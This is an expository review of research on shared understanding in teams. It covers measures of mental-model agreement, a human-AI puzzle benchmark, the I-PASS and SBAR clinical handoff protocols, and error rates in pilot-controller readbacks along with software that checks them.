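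Regular meetings let people ask questions and get immediate answers, though an hour with six people uses six hours of working time. Meetings are also worse than they seem at bringing out what only one person knows. Cramton cites research showing that groups dwell on information most members already have, partly because more people can bring it up. If each of six people has a 20% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all six will come up 74% of the time, and a fact known to just one person will come up 20% of the time. A meeting should therefore be more useful if each person has to say what has changed at their end.

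None of these studies directly compared feeds, histories and meetings. The best evidence, from Manchester, supports combining a shared record with quick questions to the person who wrote it. That person needs time to answer and may have reasons not to. Handlers gave operators less help in the month of their own performance reviews, and more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less need to look productive.

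## Measuring how far partners' understanding has diverged

Testing whether a log or a weekly meeting keeps colleagues' understanding aligned requires measuring what they believe. Three things are easy to confuse: whether partners agree, whether they are right, and whether each knows what the other believes.

### Agreement, accuracy and the unnoticed gap

Suppose Ana and Ben run a project together, and a researcher asks each of them the same ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the client has approved the budget. They give the same answer to six. The researcher also asks how many of their answers they expect to match, and both say nine. The unnoticed gap is the number of matches they expect minus the actual number, or 9 − 6 = 3.

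Another pair might match on six questions and expect to match on six. A measure of agreement alone would give both pairs the same score, but this pair is in less danger because they know they need to talk. In the fundamental common ground breakdown, partners don't ask questions because they don't suspect that their beliefs differ.

Subtracting the number of expected disagreements from the number of real ones can understate how many go unnoticed. If the only question on which Ana and Ben expect to differ is one where they agree, subtraction gives three unnoticed disagreements rather than four. It is better to ask Ana, for each question, what she thinks and what she expects Ben to say.

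None of this shows whether the answers are right. Ana and Ben could give the same wrong answer to two of the six questions on which they agree, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. The two first officers who watched flight 255 take off agreed that its flaps were extended, but the wreckage indicated that they were not.

Team researchers have mostly compared members' beliefs with each other's or with an expert's. Lim and Klein (2006) measured both in military teams and found that agreement and accuracy each predicted performance. How accurately one partner judges what the other knows is measured more often in studies of communication, such as the one in which interns predicted what their successors would remember from a handoff.

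### Turning ratings into networks

Yes-or-no questions show which facts partners share, but not how they think those facts are connected. One common way to find out has four steps:

1. The researcher lists the main concepts in the task.
2. Each partner separately rates how closely related every pair of concepts is.
3. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, keeping only the strongest links.
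4. The program compares the networks.

In the third step, Pathfinder's usual settings drop the direct link between two concepts if another route connects them and every link on that route is stronger. For example, a pilot may rate "autopilot" as close to "collision avoidance," and "collision avoidance" as close to "encounter angle." Pathfinder then drops a weaker direct link between "autopilot" and "encounter angle."

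The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of links found in either:

similarity = *C*/(*L₁* + *L₂* − *C*).

If Ana's network has 8 links, Ben's has 7, and 5 appear in both, their similarity is 5/(8 + 7 − 5) = 5/10, or 0.5. Eight concepts have 28 possible links, so two random networks with 8 and 7 links would share two on average, a similarity of about 0.15. The program can calculate this chance overlap, according to its website, *Pathfinder Networks*.

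*Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure* (Politowicz, Sato and colleagues, 2022) suggests how noisy these scores can be. In the experiment, 48 students read slides about a fictitious autopilot and then rated pairs of eight concepts. Students whose slides included more detail about the autopilot had an average similarity of 0.35 with one another, compared with 0.30 in the other group. Random networks of the same sizes would score roughly 0.26 and 0.23, so even people who had just read identical slides were not far above chance. Each student also rated every pair twice, and on average the two ratings differed for more than half the pairs. Some of the apparent difference between partners may therefore come from inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

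These ratings measure lasting knowledge of how a task works better than knowledge of its current state. Both shifts on Piper Alpha could have linked the pump, the safety valve and the permits in the same way, even though only the day shift knew the valve was missing. The number of ratings also grows quickly, from 28 for eight concepts to 190 for 20. People usually have to give them before or after the work, which avoids interrupting it but misses changes during it.

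The researcher chooses the concepts, so the networks can't include a concept that only the team has thought of. The dissertation *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing* raises this objection to scoring teams against an expert's network, and instead builds the team's model from what members say while they plan.

### Maps, questionnaires and frozen simulations

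To make a *concept map*, each partner arranges a set of concepts, for instance by putting each team member's actions in order. Ana's map might show Ben calling the client before she sends the invoice, while Ben's shows him calling afterwards. A map shows sequence and roles well, but shows less than a network about how closely ideas are related. Drawing a map also takes people away from their work.

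Questionnaires are quicker but may miss how people organize what they know. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of how similar team members' mental models were. Similarity correlated with good teamwork, such as planning and coordination, at .27 when researchers measured similarity with relatedness ratings, .17 with concept maps or card sorting, and −.05 with questionnaires. Each figure comes from six or fewer studies. Similarity was related to performance whichever method researchers used, so a questionnaire may still help identify successful teams.

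A *freeze probe* measures what people believe at a given moment. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, questions each partner separately, and then resumes the simulation. Because the researcher knows the simulation's true state, they can check the answers for accuracy as well as agreement. Asking each partner what the other would say also reveals any gap they haven't noticed. In the fuel leak simulation described earlier, a freeze after the captain's question could have shown that he and the first officer had misunderstood each other.

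But a freeze is itself an interruption, and people may lose their place. A crew asked about fuel may also infer that it matters and start checking it when they would otherwise have ignored it. Researchers can't freeze a real operation. They can question people afterward using a recording, as Nova and colleagues did with their campus game, but by then the partners may have learned things they did not know at the time.

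### Inferring beliefs from actions

Watching people work avoids these interruptions. Their conversation can provide clues, but partners seldom mention what they take for granted, so a disagreement may show in their actions first.

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes software designed to detect such disagreements during heart surgery. In one of its scenarios, the surgeon asks a resident anesthesiologist to give protamine, which reverses the blood thinner heparin. The resident should give it gradually over 5 to 10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. But doctors always give heparin all at once, and an inexperienced resident may assume that protamine works the same way. The surgeon can't see the mistake because a sterile drape separates them.

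The software can't observe what the resident believes, so it calculates how well each possible belief explains what he has done:

P(belief given actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(first action given belief) × P(second action given belief) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The software makes the same calculation for the surgeon, picks each partner's most probable belief, and reports a mismatch if the two beliefs differ.

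In an invented example, half of all residents have the wrong idea about protamine. At each step before the surgeon's request, a resident with the right idea speaks up 40% of the time, and one with the wrong idea 20% of the time. The chance of staying silent for three steps is 0.6³ = 0.216 for a resident with the right idea and 0.8³ = 0.512 for one with the wrong idea. After three silent steps, the probability that the resident is mistaken rises from 50% to 0.512/(0.512 + 0.216), or about 70%. Seo and colleagues likewise assumed that residents who communicate more are less likely to be mistaken.

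They tested the method on 300 simulated operations, 155 of which contained a mismatch. The software detected 119 of the mismatches (77%) using only what had happened up to the surgeon's request, when there was still time to prevent the error. In a second scenario, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The software detected 76% of misunderstandings while the nurse was on the way, and 98.5% when it had the full record.

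False alarms are a bigger problem. The software's overall accuracy in the protamine scenario was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a mismatch. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less serious when lives are at stake. But if only one operation in 100 involved a mismatch, the same error rates would produce about 58 false alarms for every correct one, and staff would probably start to ignore the alarms. Adjusting the software for the rarity of mismatches would reduce false alarms but also make it miss more mismatches.

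The test was also easier than real use would be, because Seo and colleagues gave the software the same rules they had used to generate the simulated behavior. With real people, the software would have to learn how each person tends to act, and cameras or sensors would have to recognize the actions.

Different beliefs can also explain the same action. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) imagine an air defense operator and a software agent who disagree about whether a friendly plane should identify a possibly hostile aircraft or go on patrol. The operator orders the patrol. She may not have noticed the aircraft, or she may know that her own side has already targeted it. Wray and colleagues suggest that the agent keep separate models of its own beliefs, its partner's likely beliefs and the beliefs it thinks they share. It would still need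 to ask the operator a question to tell the two explanations apart.

### Whether better scores go with better teams

Researchers use *team cognition* as an umbrella term for how team members organize their knowledge and divide it among themselves. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of it, and *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated that analysis with newer research. Both papers distinguish similar knowledge, where members' mental models match one another's or an expert's, from knowledge that members divide among themselves while keeping track of who knows what.

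| Relation to team performance | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correlations | 60 | 107 |
| Number of teams | 3,512 | 7,775 |
| Team cognition overall | .38 | .35 |
| Similar knowledge | .32 | .39 |
| Knowing who knows what | .44 | .29 |

A correlation of .35 is moderate. If scores for team cognition and performance both follow a bell curve, the one of two randomly chosen teams with better team cognition will also perform better about 61% of the time. The .35 includes a correction for imperfect measurement. Without it, the average correlation was .30.

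Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, also found a correlation of .35, but from 107 studies of 7,778 teams. These numbers are so close to those of 2017 that the two analyses probably share most of their data, and the later result therefore adds little independent support. The 2021 paper's new contribution was to compare kinds of teams, for which the correlation ranged from .22 to .42. Niler and colleagues expected shared understanding to matter more when people work apart, because colleagues in one place can catch misunderstandings as they interact. They report that the results support this, although the correlation for geographically dispersed teams was .35, no higher than the overall average.

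Correlations can't show that a team would improve if its members understood one another better. Success may give people time to talk, and good teams may be better at many things. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation with team performance was .44 when someone rated performance and .31 when researchers measured it objectively. Some raters may have given higher marks to teams that looked well coordinated.

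### When partners should know different things

A more basic objection is that similarity is the wrong target for people with different roles, whose knowledge should be complementary. An anesthesiologist doesn't need to know everything the surgeon knows, and a team whose members all knew the same things would waste much of its capacity.

The 2010 figures support the objection, since performance was more closely related to knowing who knows what than to having similar knowledge. The 2017 figures showed the reverse, but results varied so much between studies that neither ranking looks reliable. Many studies also measured knowledge of who knows what by asking members how well their team divided and coordinated its expertise, and people can be too optimistic about this, as the interns were about their handoffs.

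A team can set different targets for different matters. Ana and Ben need the same answer to "Who is calling the client?" but only one of them has to understand the tax rules, provided the other knows whom to ask. A useful test would score agreement only where a difference could cause trouble. Even if Ana knows who the tax expert is, she may not know whether the expert has heard about this morning's change, so a team can score well on knowing whom to ask and still have a large unnoticed gap.

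Specialization can also change a team's scores over time. Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001), in *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, measured the same teams repeatedly and found that as members took on more distinct roles, they interacted less and their mental models became less similar. A single measurement at the start would have missed this change. Some of the divergence may have been harmless specialization, but less interaction also gives people fewer chances to discover a harmful difference.

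### A puzzle for a person and an AI model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from research on pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more. The same pieces recur in new arrangements, so a pair that settles on a name such as "the spiral" can reuse it.

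Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, half of them as Helpers and half as Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress after each of the Worker's messages. The researchers recorded whether the finished pattern was exactly right, how many words the partners used and how they referred to the pieces. They used a newer model to label messages as presenting an instruction, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the partner had said.

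Pairs got the pattern right more often when they had the shared picture, but they did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. They used about as many words with the picture as without it, whereas pairs of people in earlier studies talked more when they lacked a shared view. Without the picture, human Helpers made fewer repairs and the model asked for less clarification as the Worker, even though repairs and clarification were more necessary.

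Poelitz and colleagues think people may have stopped asking questions because the model did not build on them. In the chat logs, one participant asked, "is that right?", and the model answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. Another participant told the model to rotate a striped piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People did adapt to the model, for instance by using labels it had introduced, such as "ID16".

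The benchmark comes close to measuring the gap in understanding that partners haven't noticed, although neither partner is asked what the other believes. A puzzle was supposed to end only when both partners agreed that they had solved it, so a wrong pattern usually meant they had agreed on a mistake, unless the person had given up or run out of time.

With only ten people in each combination of role and view, the study could easily have missed small effects. It had no human pairs, so the comparison with human partners depends on earlier experiments, some of which used speech. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to GPT-4.1, and newer models may ask better questions and remember corrections. The whole session took about half an hour, which is too short to test whether an instruction is retained when software summarizes the earlier part of a long task.

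## Structured handoff protocols

A structured handoff protocol is a fixed list of topics that two people cover when one hands work to the other. The Joint Commission has listed better handoffs as a national safety goal since 2006 and recommends such lists, although there was little evidence for them at the time. *Residents' and attending physicians' handoffs* (Riesenberg, Leitzsch and colleagues, 2009) found that writers on the subject largely agreed on what to recommend, but only six of 18 studies included any measure of how well handoffs worked.

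The best-studied protocol today is I-PASS, which a group of pediatric researchers developed for residents handing over patients at the end of a shift.

### One patient, five elements

Suppose a six-year-old named Mia came into the hospital this morning with a severe asthma attack. At 7 p.m., Dr. Lee hands her over to Dr. Osei, who will cover the night.

Lee starts with *illness severity*. He calls Mia a "watcher," a patient who may get worse, rather than "stable" or "unstable." Osei is taking on many patients at once. Without the label, she might know all the facts about Mia but not realize that she should see Mia early.

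The *patient summary* comes next. Mia spent three days in intensive care with an attack last year. She now needs an inhaled drug every two hours and a little oxygen. Osei needs this summary because she wasn't there for any of it.

The *action list* covers what Osei has to do: examine Mia at 9 p.m. and midnight, and look up a blood test result at 10. Until now these plans were only in Lee's memory, and he is about to go home.

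Lee then covers *situation awareness and contingency plans* by warning Osei that Mia goes quiet when she is struggling to breathe, so people may think she has settled. If she needs the drug more often than every two hours, Osei should call intensive care at once, because last year Mia deteriorated within an hour.

The last element is *synthesis by receiver*, in which Osei sums up the case in her own words and asks questions. She says that Mia is a watcher, that she will examine her at nine and midnight, and that if Mia is quiet she will let her sleep. Lee stops her there because quietness is the sign that worries him.

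The last two elements do more than pass on facts. The summary describes Mia at 7 p.m. and goes out of date as soon as her condition changes. The contingency plan covers what Osei should do when that happens, and includes Lee's reason, which she can use if Mia gets worse in a way he didn't foresee. Osei could not have asked about the quietness because she didn't know it mattered. On Piper Alpha, such a plan would have been "If pump B fails, don't restart pump A, because its safety valve is off."

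The synthesis gives Lee better evidence than a nod would. Osei's mistake showed only when she said what she was going to do.

### SBAR

The main alternative is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It began in the US Navy, according to *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters of Intensive Care Unit Patients?* (Verholen, Vogt and colleagues, 2021). If Mia gets worse at 1 a.m., a nurse might phone Osei and say that Mia is breathing much faster (situation), that she came in with asthma and has needed her drug every two hours (background), that she seems to be tiring (assessment), and that Osei should come now (recommendation).

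SBAR suits a single problem that needs a decision. Nobody knows at a shift handoff which problem will come up, and SBAR has no separate place for contingency plans or for the receiver's reply. Some hospitals use it for handoffs anyway. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues) describes an earlier review of 11 SBAR studies. Five covered handoffs, four covered nurses phoning doctors about a change in a patient, and two covered communication in general. Patient safety improved significantly in five of the 11 studies, but the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as low.

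It is also unclear how closely people follow SBAR at work. A second review that McCarthy and colleagues describe found that adherence improved greatly only in classroom studies, and showed small to moderate improvements in hospitals and clinics.

### The nine-hospital study

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS with pediatric residents at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted medical errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions.

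A research nurse at each hospital reviewed patients' records and orders five days a week and gathered reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors, who did not know which period an incident came from, then judged whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that harmed a patient) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
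| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

With I-PASS, errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4), and residents spent no less time with patients. AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, called I-PASS "the gold standard" for handoffs.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but at three the error rate did not fall significantly. At two of those three it rose, from 22.1 to 26.0 and from 19.0 to 20.2 per 100 admissions, though both increases could be due to chance. At another hospital, the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall rate would have fallen by about 17%.

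The pattern across error types is also puzzling. Medication errors made up about half the total and barely changed. About 40% of the overall fall came from errors classed as "other and multifactorial". Errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical examination fell from 43 to none, which is hard to attribute to better handoffs alone.

### What a before-and-after study cannot show

The study had no hospitals that went without I-PASS during the same months. If a hospital also hired more nurses or improved its software that year, the benefit would look like an effect of I-PASS. The hospitals started in three waves, so no single event is likely to explain the whole fall, but patient safety may have been improving generally.

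Starmer and colleagues point out that unpreventable adverse events hardly changed. This is some evidence that the nurses, who knew which period they were in, did not search less thoroughly after I-PASS was introduced. But any other safety improvement would also have reduced preventable events without changing unpreventable ones. Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't prove that I-PASS caused the fall in preventable events, though they consider it the most likely cause.

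The mnemonic was also only one part of the intervention, and the study can't separate the effects of the different parts. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-playing session, and could study a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign with posters and a logo.

An earlier study by the same group suggests that the choice of mnemonic may not matter much. The researchers introduced a different one, SIGNOUT?, along with training and a quiet room for handoffs. AHRQ reports that errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, a steeper drop than after I-PASS. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and it covered only two wards of one hospital.

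### Results from later studies

AHRQ's reviewers looked for studies of 12 handoff protocols used within hospital units and found more than one study for only two of them, I-PASS and SBAR. They had moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient safety and low certainty that SBAR does. They raised their certainty about I-PASS from low to moderate partly because there are strong theoretical reasons to expect it to work and because similar practices have helped in fields such as air travel.

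The review includes two randomized trials of I-PASS, one in pediatric intensive care units in Argentina and one in intensive care units in the United States. Units began using the program at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units already using it with those still waiting. Neither trial found a significant effect on patient outcomes.

One possible explanation is that many of the outcomes, such as length of stay and preventable deaths, were too insensitive. In the nine-hospital study, preventable adverse events fell by 1.4 per 100 admissions. If one in 20 of those events would have been fatal, I-PASS would prevent about seven deaths per 10,000 admissions, too few for most trials to detect. But McCarthy and colleagues list preventable adverse events among the outcomes of the randomized trials they reviewed, so insensitive measures may not explain every disappointing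 result.

Another explanation is that I-PASS works less well outside the group that developed it. Almost all the evidence that it improves patient outcomes comes from that group. Studies elsewhere, with stronger designs, more often found no benefit.

These explanations are hard to separate because the developers used both the full training program and a sensitive measure of errors, while other researchers often lacked one or the other. A randomized trial of the full program that counted errors as carefully as the nine-hospital study would help distinguish between the explanations.

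Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Physician inpatient handoffs*, found similarly mixed results across 42 studies of ways to improve doctors' handoffs. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, medical errors in three of seven, and deaths in none of four. Counting significant results can understate a remedy's benefits, because small studies often fail to detect them. Programs that combined training with a change in structure succeeded more often.

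*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers of I-PASS later introduced it at 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, with help from outside coaches. Each month, residents reported how many of their patients were harmed because of a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and reports of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of about 47%.

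This is weaker evidence than the nine-hospital study. Like that study, it had no control group, and it relied on residents to decide which harms were due to handoffs. Residents who have just been taught a better handoff method may be less inclined to blame the handoff for a harm. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no ties to the company. One of them, Christopher Landrigan, says in *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* that effective programs reduce harmful errors by 30% to 50% in almost any setting. The randomized trials do not support such a broad claim unless hospitals where I-PASS failed are not counted as having "effective" programs.

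### A checklist that few doctors used

Verholen and colleagues ran a randomized trial of ISBAR3, a version of SBAR that adds identification, read-back and risk. Doctors on seven intensive care wards in Aachen, Germany, received tablets with a handover checklist. The checklist was ISBAR3 in some months and a list of topics with little bearing on safety, such as vaccination and insurance, in others, so that the doctors would use a checklist in both periods.

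Among 1,038 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay, returns to intensive care, or organ failure on the second day. Organ failure scores on the first day were worse with ISBAR3, which Verholen and colleagues attribute to patients who were already sicker when they arrived. (AHRQ's report mistakenly describes these scores as better, but McCarthy and colleagues' journal version has them right.)

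However, doctors used ISBAR3 in only 25.4% of handovers, and nobody had trained them to use it. The trial therefore mostly compared handovers without ISBAR3 with each other. It is better evidence of what happens when a hospital gives doctors a form and little else. Doctors used ISBAR3 about twice as often in the morning as in the evening, and the researchers suspect this was because senior doctors, who were around on weekday mornings, encouraged it.

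### When a form gets in the way

Several handoff researchers, including Emily Patterson, Robert Wears, Michael Cohen and Brian Hilligoss, have argued that standard forms can crowd out judgment and dialogue. A form's designer has to choose its headings before knowing what will matter about a particular patient. A doctor who has to fill in every heading may stop thinking about what the colleague taking over most needs to hear. The two doctors may also need to work out together what is wrong with the patient, and they are less likely to do so if one is reading out a list.

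For *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 clinicians in Atlanta whose department had tried a written I-PASS form. Staff used the form 45% of the time during the pilot, then abandoned it. One participant called it "just another thing to check off," and some suspected that the night staff never read what they wrote. Most preferred to send a chat message about the patients who worried them, because the other clinician could reply.

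Time was a large part of the problem. One participant described night staff covering about 100 patients. At 2.5 minutes per patient, spoken I-PASS handoffs would take more than four hours. In the nine-hospital study, the recorded handoff sessions covered about 11 patients on average, which takes less than half an hour.

Even when people keep filling in a form, they may neglect the parts that need the most thought. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that surgical staff were still including more of the required information than before 18 months after they adopted an electronic version of I-PASS. But they used the contingency section less over time, and they labeled only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which the researchers think is too few. The researchers checked whether staff had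 filled in each section, not whether the information was correct. Rates of readmission and several complications did not change.

Defenders of I-PASS can reply that it makes dialogue part of the handoff. In the 32-hospital study, senior doctors rated the receiver's synthesis as very good or excellent in 31% of the handoffs they observed before the program and 83% afterwards. These doctors were also promoting I-PASS, so their ratings may be generous. Still, many receivers probably said little before the program and more afterwards. The Atlanta clinicians had tried a form and chat messages without the rest of the program, so their experience is a stronger objection to paperwork than to the full program.

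A common compromise is to write full handoffs only for patients who need watching or have something to follow up, as several of the Atlanta clinicians suggested. This saves time for the patients who seem to need it most, but it depends on the outgoing doctor correctly judging who is stable. If that judgment is wrong, the night doctor will have the least information about a patient who gets worse.

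### What good handoffs share in other industries

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, studied how people hand over work at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railroad dispatch center and a Toronto ambulance dispatch center. They checked notes from earlier observations for 21 strategies that might improve handoffs, and found 19 of them in at least one setting. The two they never found were repeating information back and covering topics in the same order every time.

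This complicates the argument that hospitals should adopt standard forms because other dangerous industries have done so. Workers in these four settings managed without a fixed order, even though those in mission control and nuclear plants must communicate carefully. But they could see much of the current situation at a glance on displays, which doctors often lack. A night doctor can't see dozens of patients at once and may need a list more.

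In all four settings, people normally handed over face to face, and the incoming worker asked questions. Incoming workers also checked the system themselves, and in most settings they read recent log entries before the conversation. They therefore arrived with their own questions and did not depend entirely on what the outgoing worker thought to mention. At mission control, the researchers recorded 75 questions in 16 handoffs. Most were requests for updates or details, but eight were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

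People also made it obvious who was in charge. The incoming worker took over the desk seat or the audio system, and one ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the outgoing person had finished. Workers finished short critical tasks before handing over. A hospital form can include the right information and still leave colleagues unsure which doctor to call. Gorder's university news release about the study, *Strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals*, suggests that nurses could pass on a handheld device with their notes, so that whoever holds it is clearly on duty.

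Mission control went further than the other settings. Outgoing controllers wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift and explained where their team stood on decisions that might come up again. In one case, a power unit on the shuttle had a hydraulic leak. The outgoing controller thought the crew should turn the unit off during the return to Earth, but flight managers had decided to leave it on. Because the incoming controller knew the team's view and the reason for it, he could argue for turning the unit off if the managers reconsidered.

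Patterson and colleagues described what people in these jobs do but did not measure whether any of these strategies prevented errors, so the benefits are plausible but untested. They may also have missed some strategies, because they relied on notes that observers had taken for other purposes.

Mission control also scheduled an hour's overlap, during which the outgoing controller watched the incoming controller work. This could reveal a misunderstanding neither had noticed while talking. In the other three settings, the outgoing worker stayed on only if it seemed necessary, so someone first had to suspect that the handoff had gone wrong.

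## Readback and closed-loop communication

Under I-PASS, the doctor taking over sums up each case in her own words. Pilots and air traffic controllers use a quicker check many times an hour. The pilot repeats the safety-related parts of an instruction (the *readback*), and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them (the *hearback*).

### One clearance and the ways it can fail

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) transcribes a recorded exchange in which a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 180 degrees, join an airway and descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot read back a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was 16,000 or 12,000. The controller repeated the correct numbers, and the pilot then read both back correctly. The pilot has to read back the correction too, because it can also be misunderstood. In another recording,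 a pilot mistook a speed of 230 knots for a heading and repeated the mistake after hearing the correction. Nobody corrected the second mistake in the rest of the recording.

Sometimes there is no readback to check. One pilot, told to change radio frequency, answered only "roger," then had to call back and ask for the frequency.

A wrong readback does more harm when the controller misses it. A pilot told to descend to 12,000 feet read back 2,000, and the controller moved on to the next item. Another pilot read back both the speed and the altimeter setting incorrectly, and the controller corrected only the altimeter setting, which came last. Cardosi points out that people tend to hear what they expect, and a busy controller may already be thinking about the next clearance. In 2009, a small plane and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety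 Foundation, the NTSB's probable causes included a controller's personal phone call, which distracted him from correcting the pilot's readback of a frequency.

A readback can also match an instruction that was itself wrong, as when a controller gives the wrong frequency and the pilot repeats it accurately. Hearing it repeated gives the controller a second chance to catch the mistake, but only if they recognize that the frequency is wrong. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, cite an earlier study of official reports in which 14% of losses of radio contact were attributed to a controller giving the wrong frequency.

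Even a correct readback of a correct instruction doesn't guarantee the right action. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describe a pilot who read back the right frequency and then dialed the wrong one. They also describe a pilot who accepted an instruction meant for another plane from the same airline. In 79 cases the pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and more than half of these mismatches went uncorrected.

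### How often controllers catch mistakes

The two studies by Cardosi and colleagues and Cardosi's *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994) used recordings from American control centers and airports. Lennertz and colleagues repeated the en route analysis with recordings from June 2016.

| Study | Hours of recordings | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
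|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, airport towers | about 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach and departure | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

In total, pilots made 136 mistakes in 22,598 instructions, or about one in 166. Controllers caught 68% of them, which left one uncorrected mistake in roughly every 500 instructions. The differences between the rows are less certain because some rest on only a handful of cases.

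Controllers handling approaches and departures missed 55% of the wrong headings that pilots read back, but only 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that altitudes and frequencies may be easier to check because a controller assigns the same ones over and over. En route, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but produced 26% of the errors.

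Missing readbacks were more common than wrong ones. In the approach and departure recordings, pilots gave a full readback 60% of the time, a partial one 26% of the time, and only an acknowledgment 5% of the time. There were nearly six bare acknowledgments for every wrong readback. The researchers listened to one position for an hour at a time, so they could seldom tell whether a pilot who said "roger" had misheard.

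The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analyzed 51 hours of en route recordings from 2006 and counted small omissions as faults. By that standard, about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty, nearly all because the pilot left something out. Controllers presumably let most of these omissions pass, and many were probably harmless. The lower figures in the table count only cases where a pilot said something different from what the controller said.

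### Tenerife

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. Spain's official investigation reconstructed the radio exchange just before the collision. A KLM plane stood in fog at one end of the runway while a Pan Am plane was still taxiing along the runway toward it.

The controller gave the KLM crew the route they should fly after takeoff. This was not permission to take off, although the message contained the word "takeoff." The first officer read the route back correctly. During the readback, the captain started the takeoff, and the first officer ended it by saying, "We are now at takeoff."

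The controller, who thought he meant that the plane was in position and waiting, answered "OK" and then told the crew to stand by for takeoff. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, so the KLM crew heard "OK" and then a squeal. Seconds later their flight engineer overheard another message about the Pan Am plane and asked whether it was off the runway, and the captain said that it was.

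The readback confirmed the route, but the crew and the controller differed over whether the plane had permission to take off, which the readback did not cover. The controller's "OK" then sounded like confirmation. The investigators blamed the captain's decision to take off without clearance and also recommended keeping the word "takeoff" out of route clearances.

### Software that checks readbacks

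In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares each readback with the instruction before it. A small classifier first predicts whether the reply is a readback that is correct, incorrect, incomplete or worded in a nonstandard way, or not a readback at all. The system then finds similar exchanges and gives them, with the prediction, to a language model, which interprets each speaker's message item by item before making the final decision.

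The system classified 91% of 1,140 test exchanges correctly, compared with 87% for the classifier alone. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%.

The test exchanges came from real Chinese air traffic, but real errors are so rare that Deng and colleagues made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. Only 48% of the readbacks in the test set were correct. If the system caught 91% of wrong readbacks in ordinary traffic and wrongly flagged 9% of correct ones, it would raise about 55 real alarms and 895 false ones in 10,000 exchanges with 60 wrong readbacks. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of danger. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which language models must identify each readback error and rate how serious it is.

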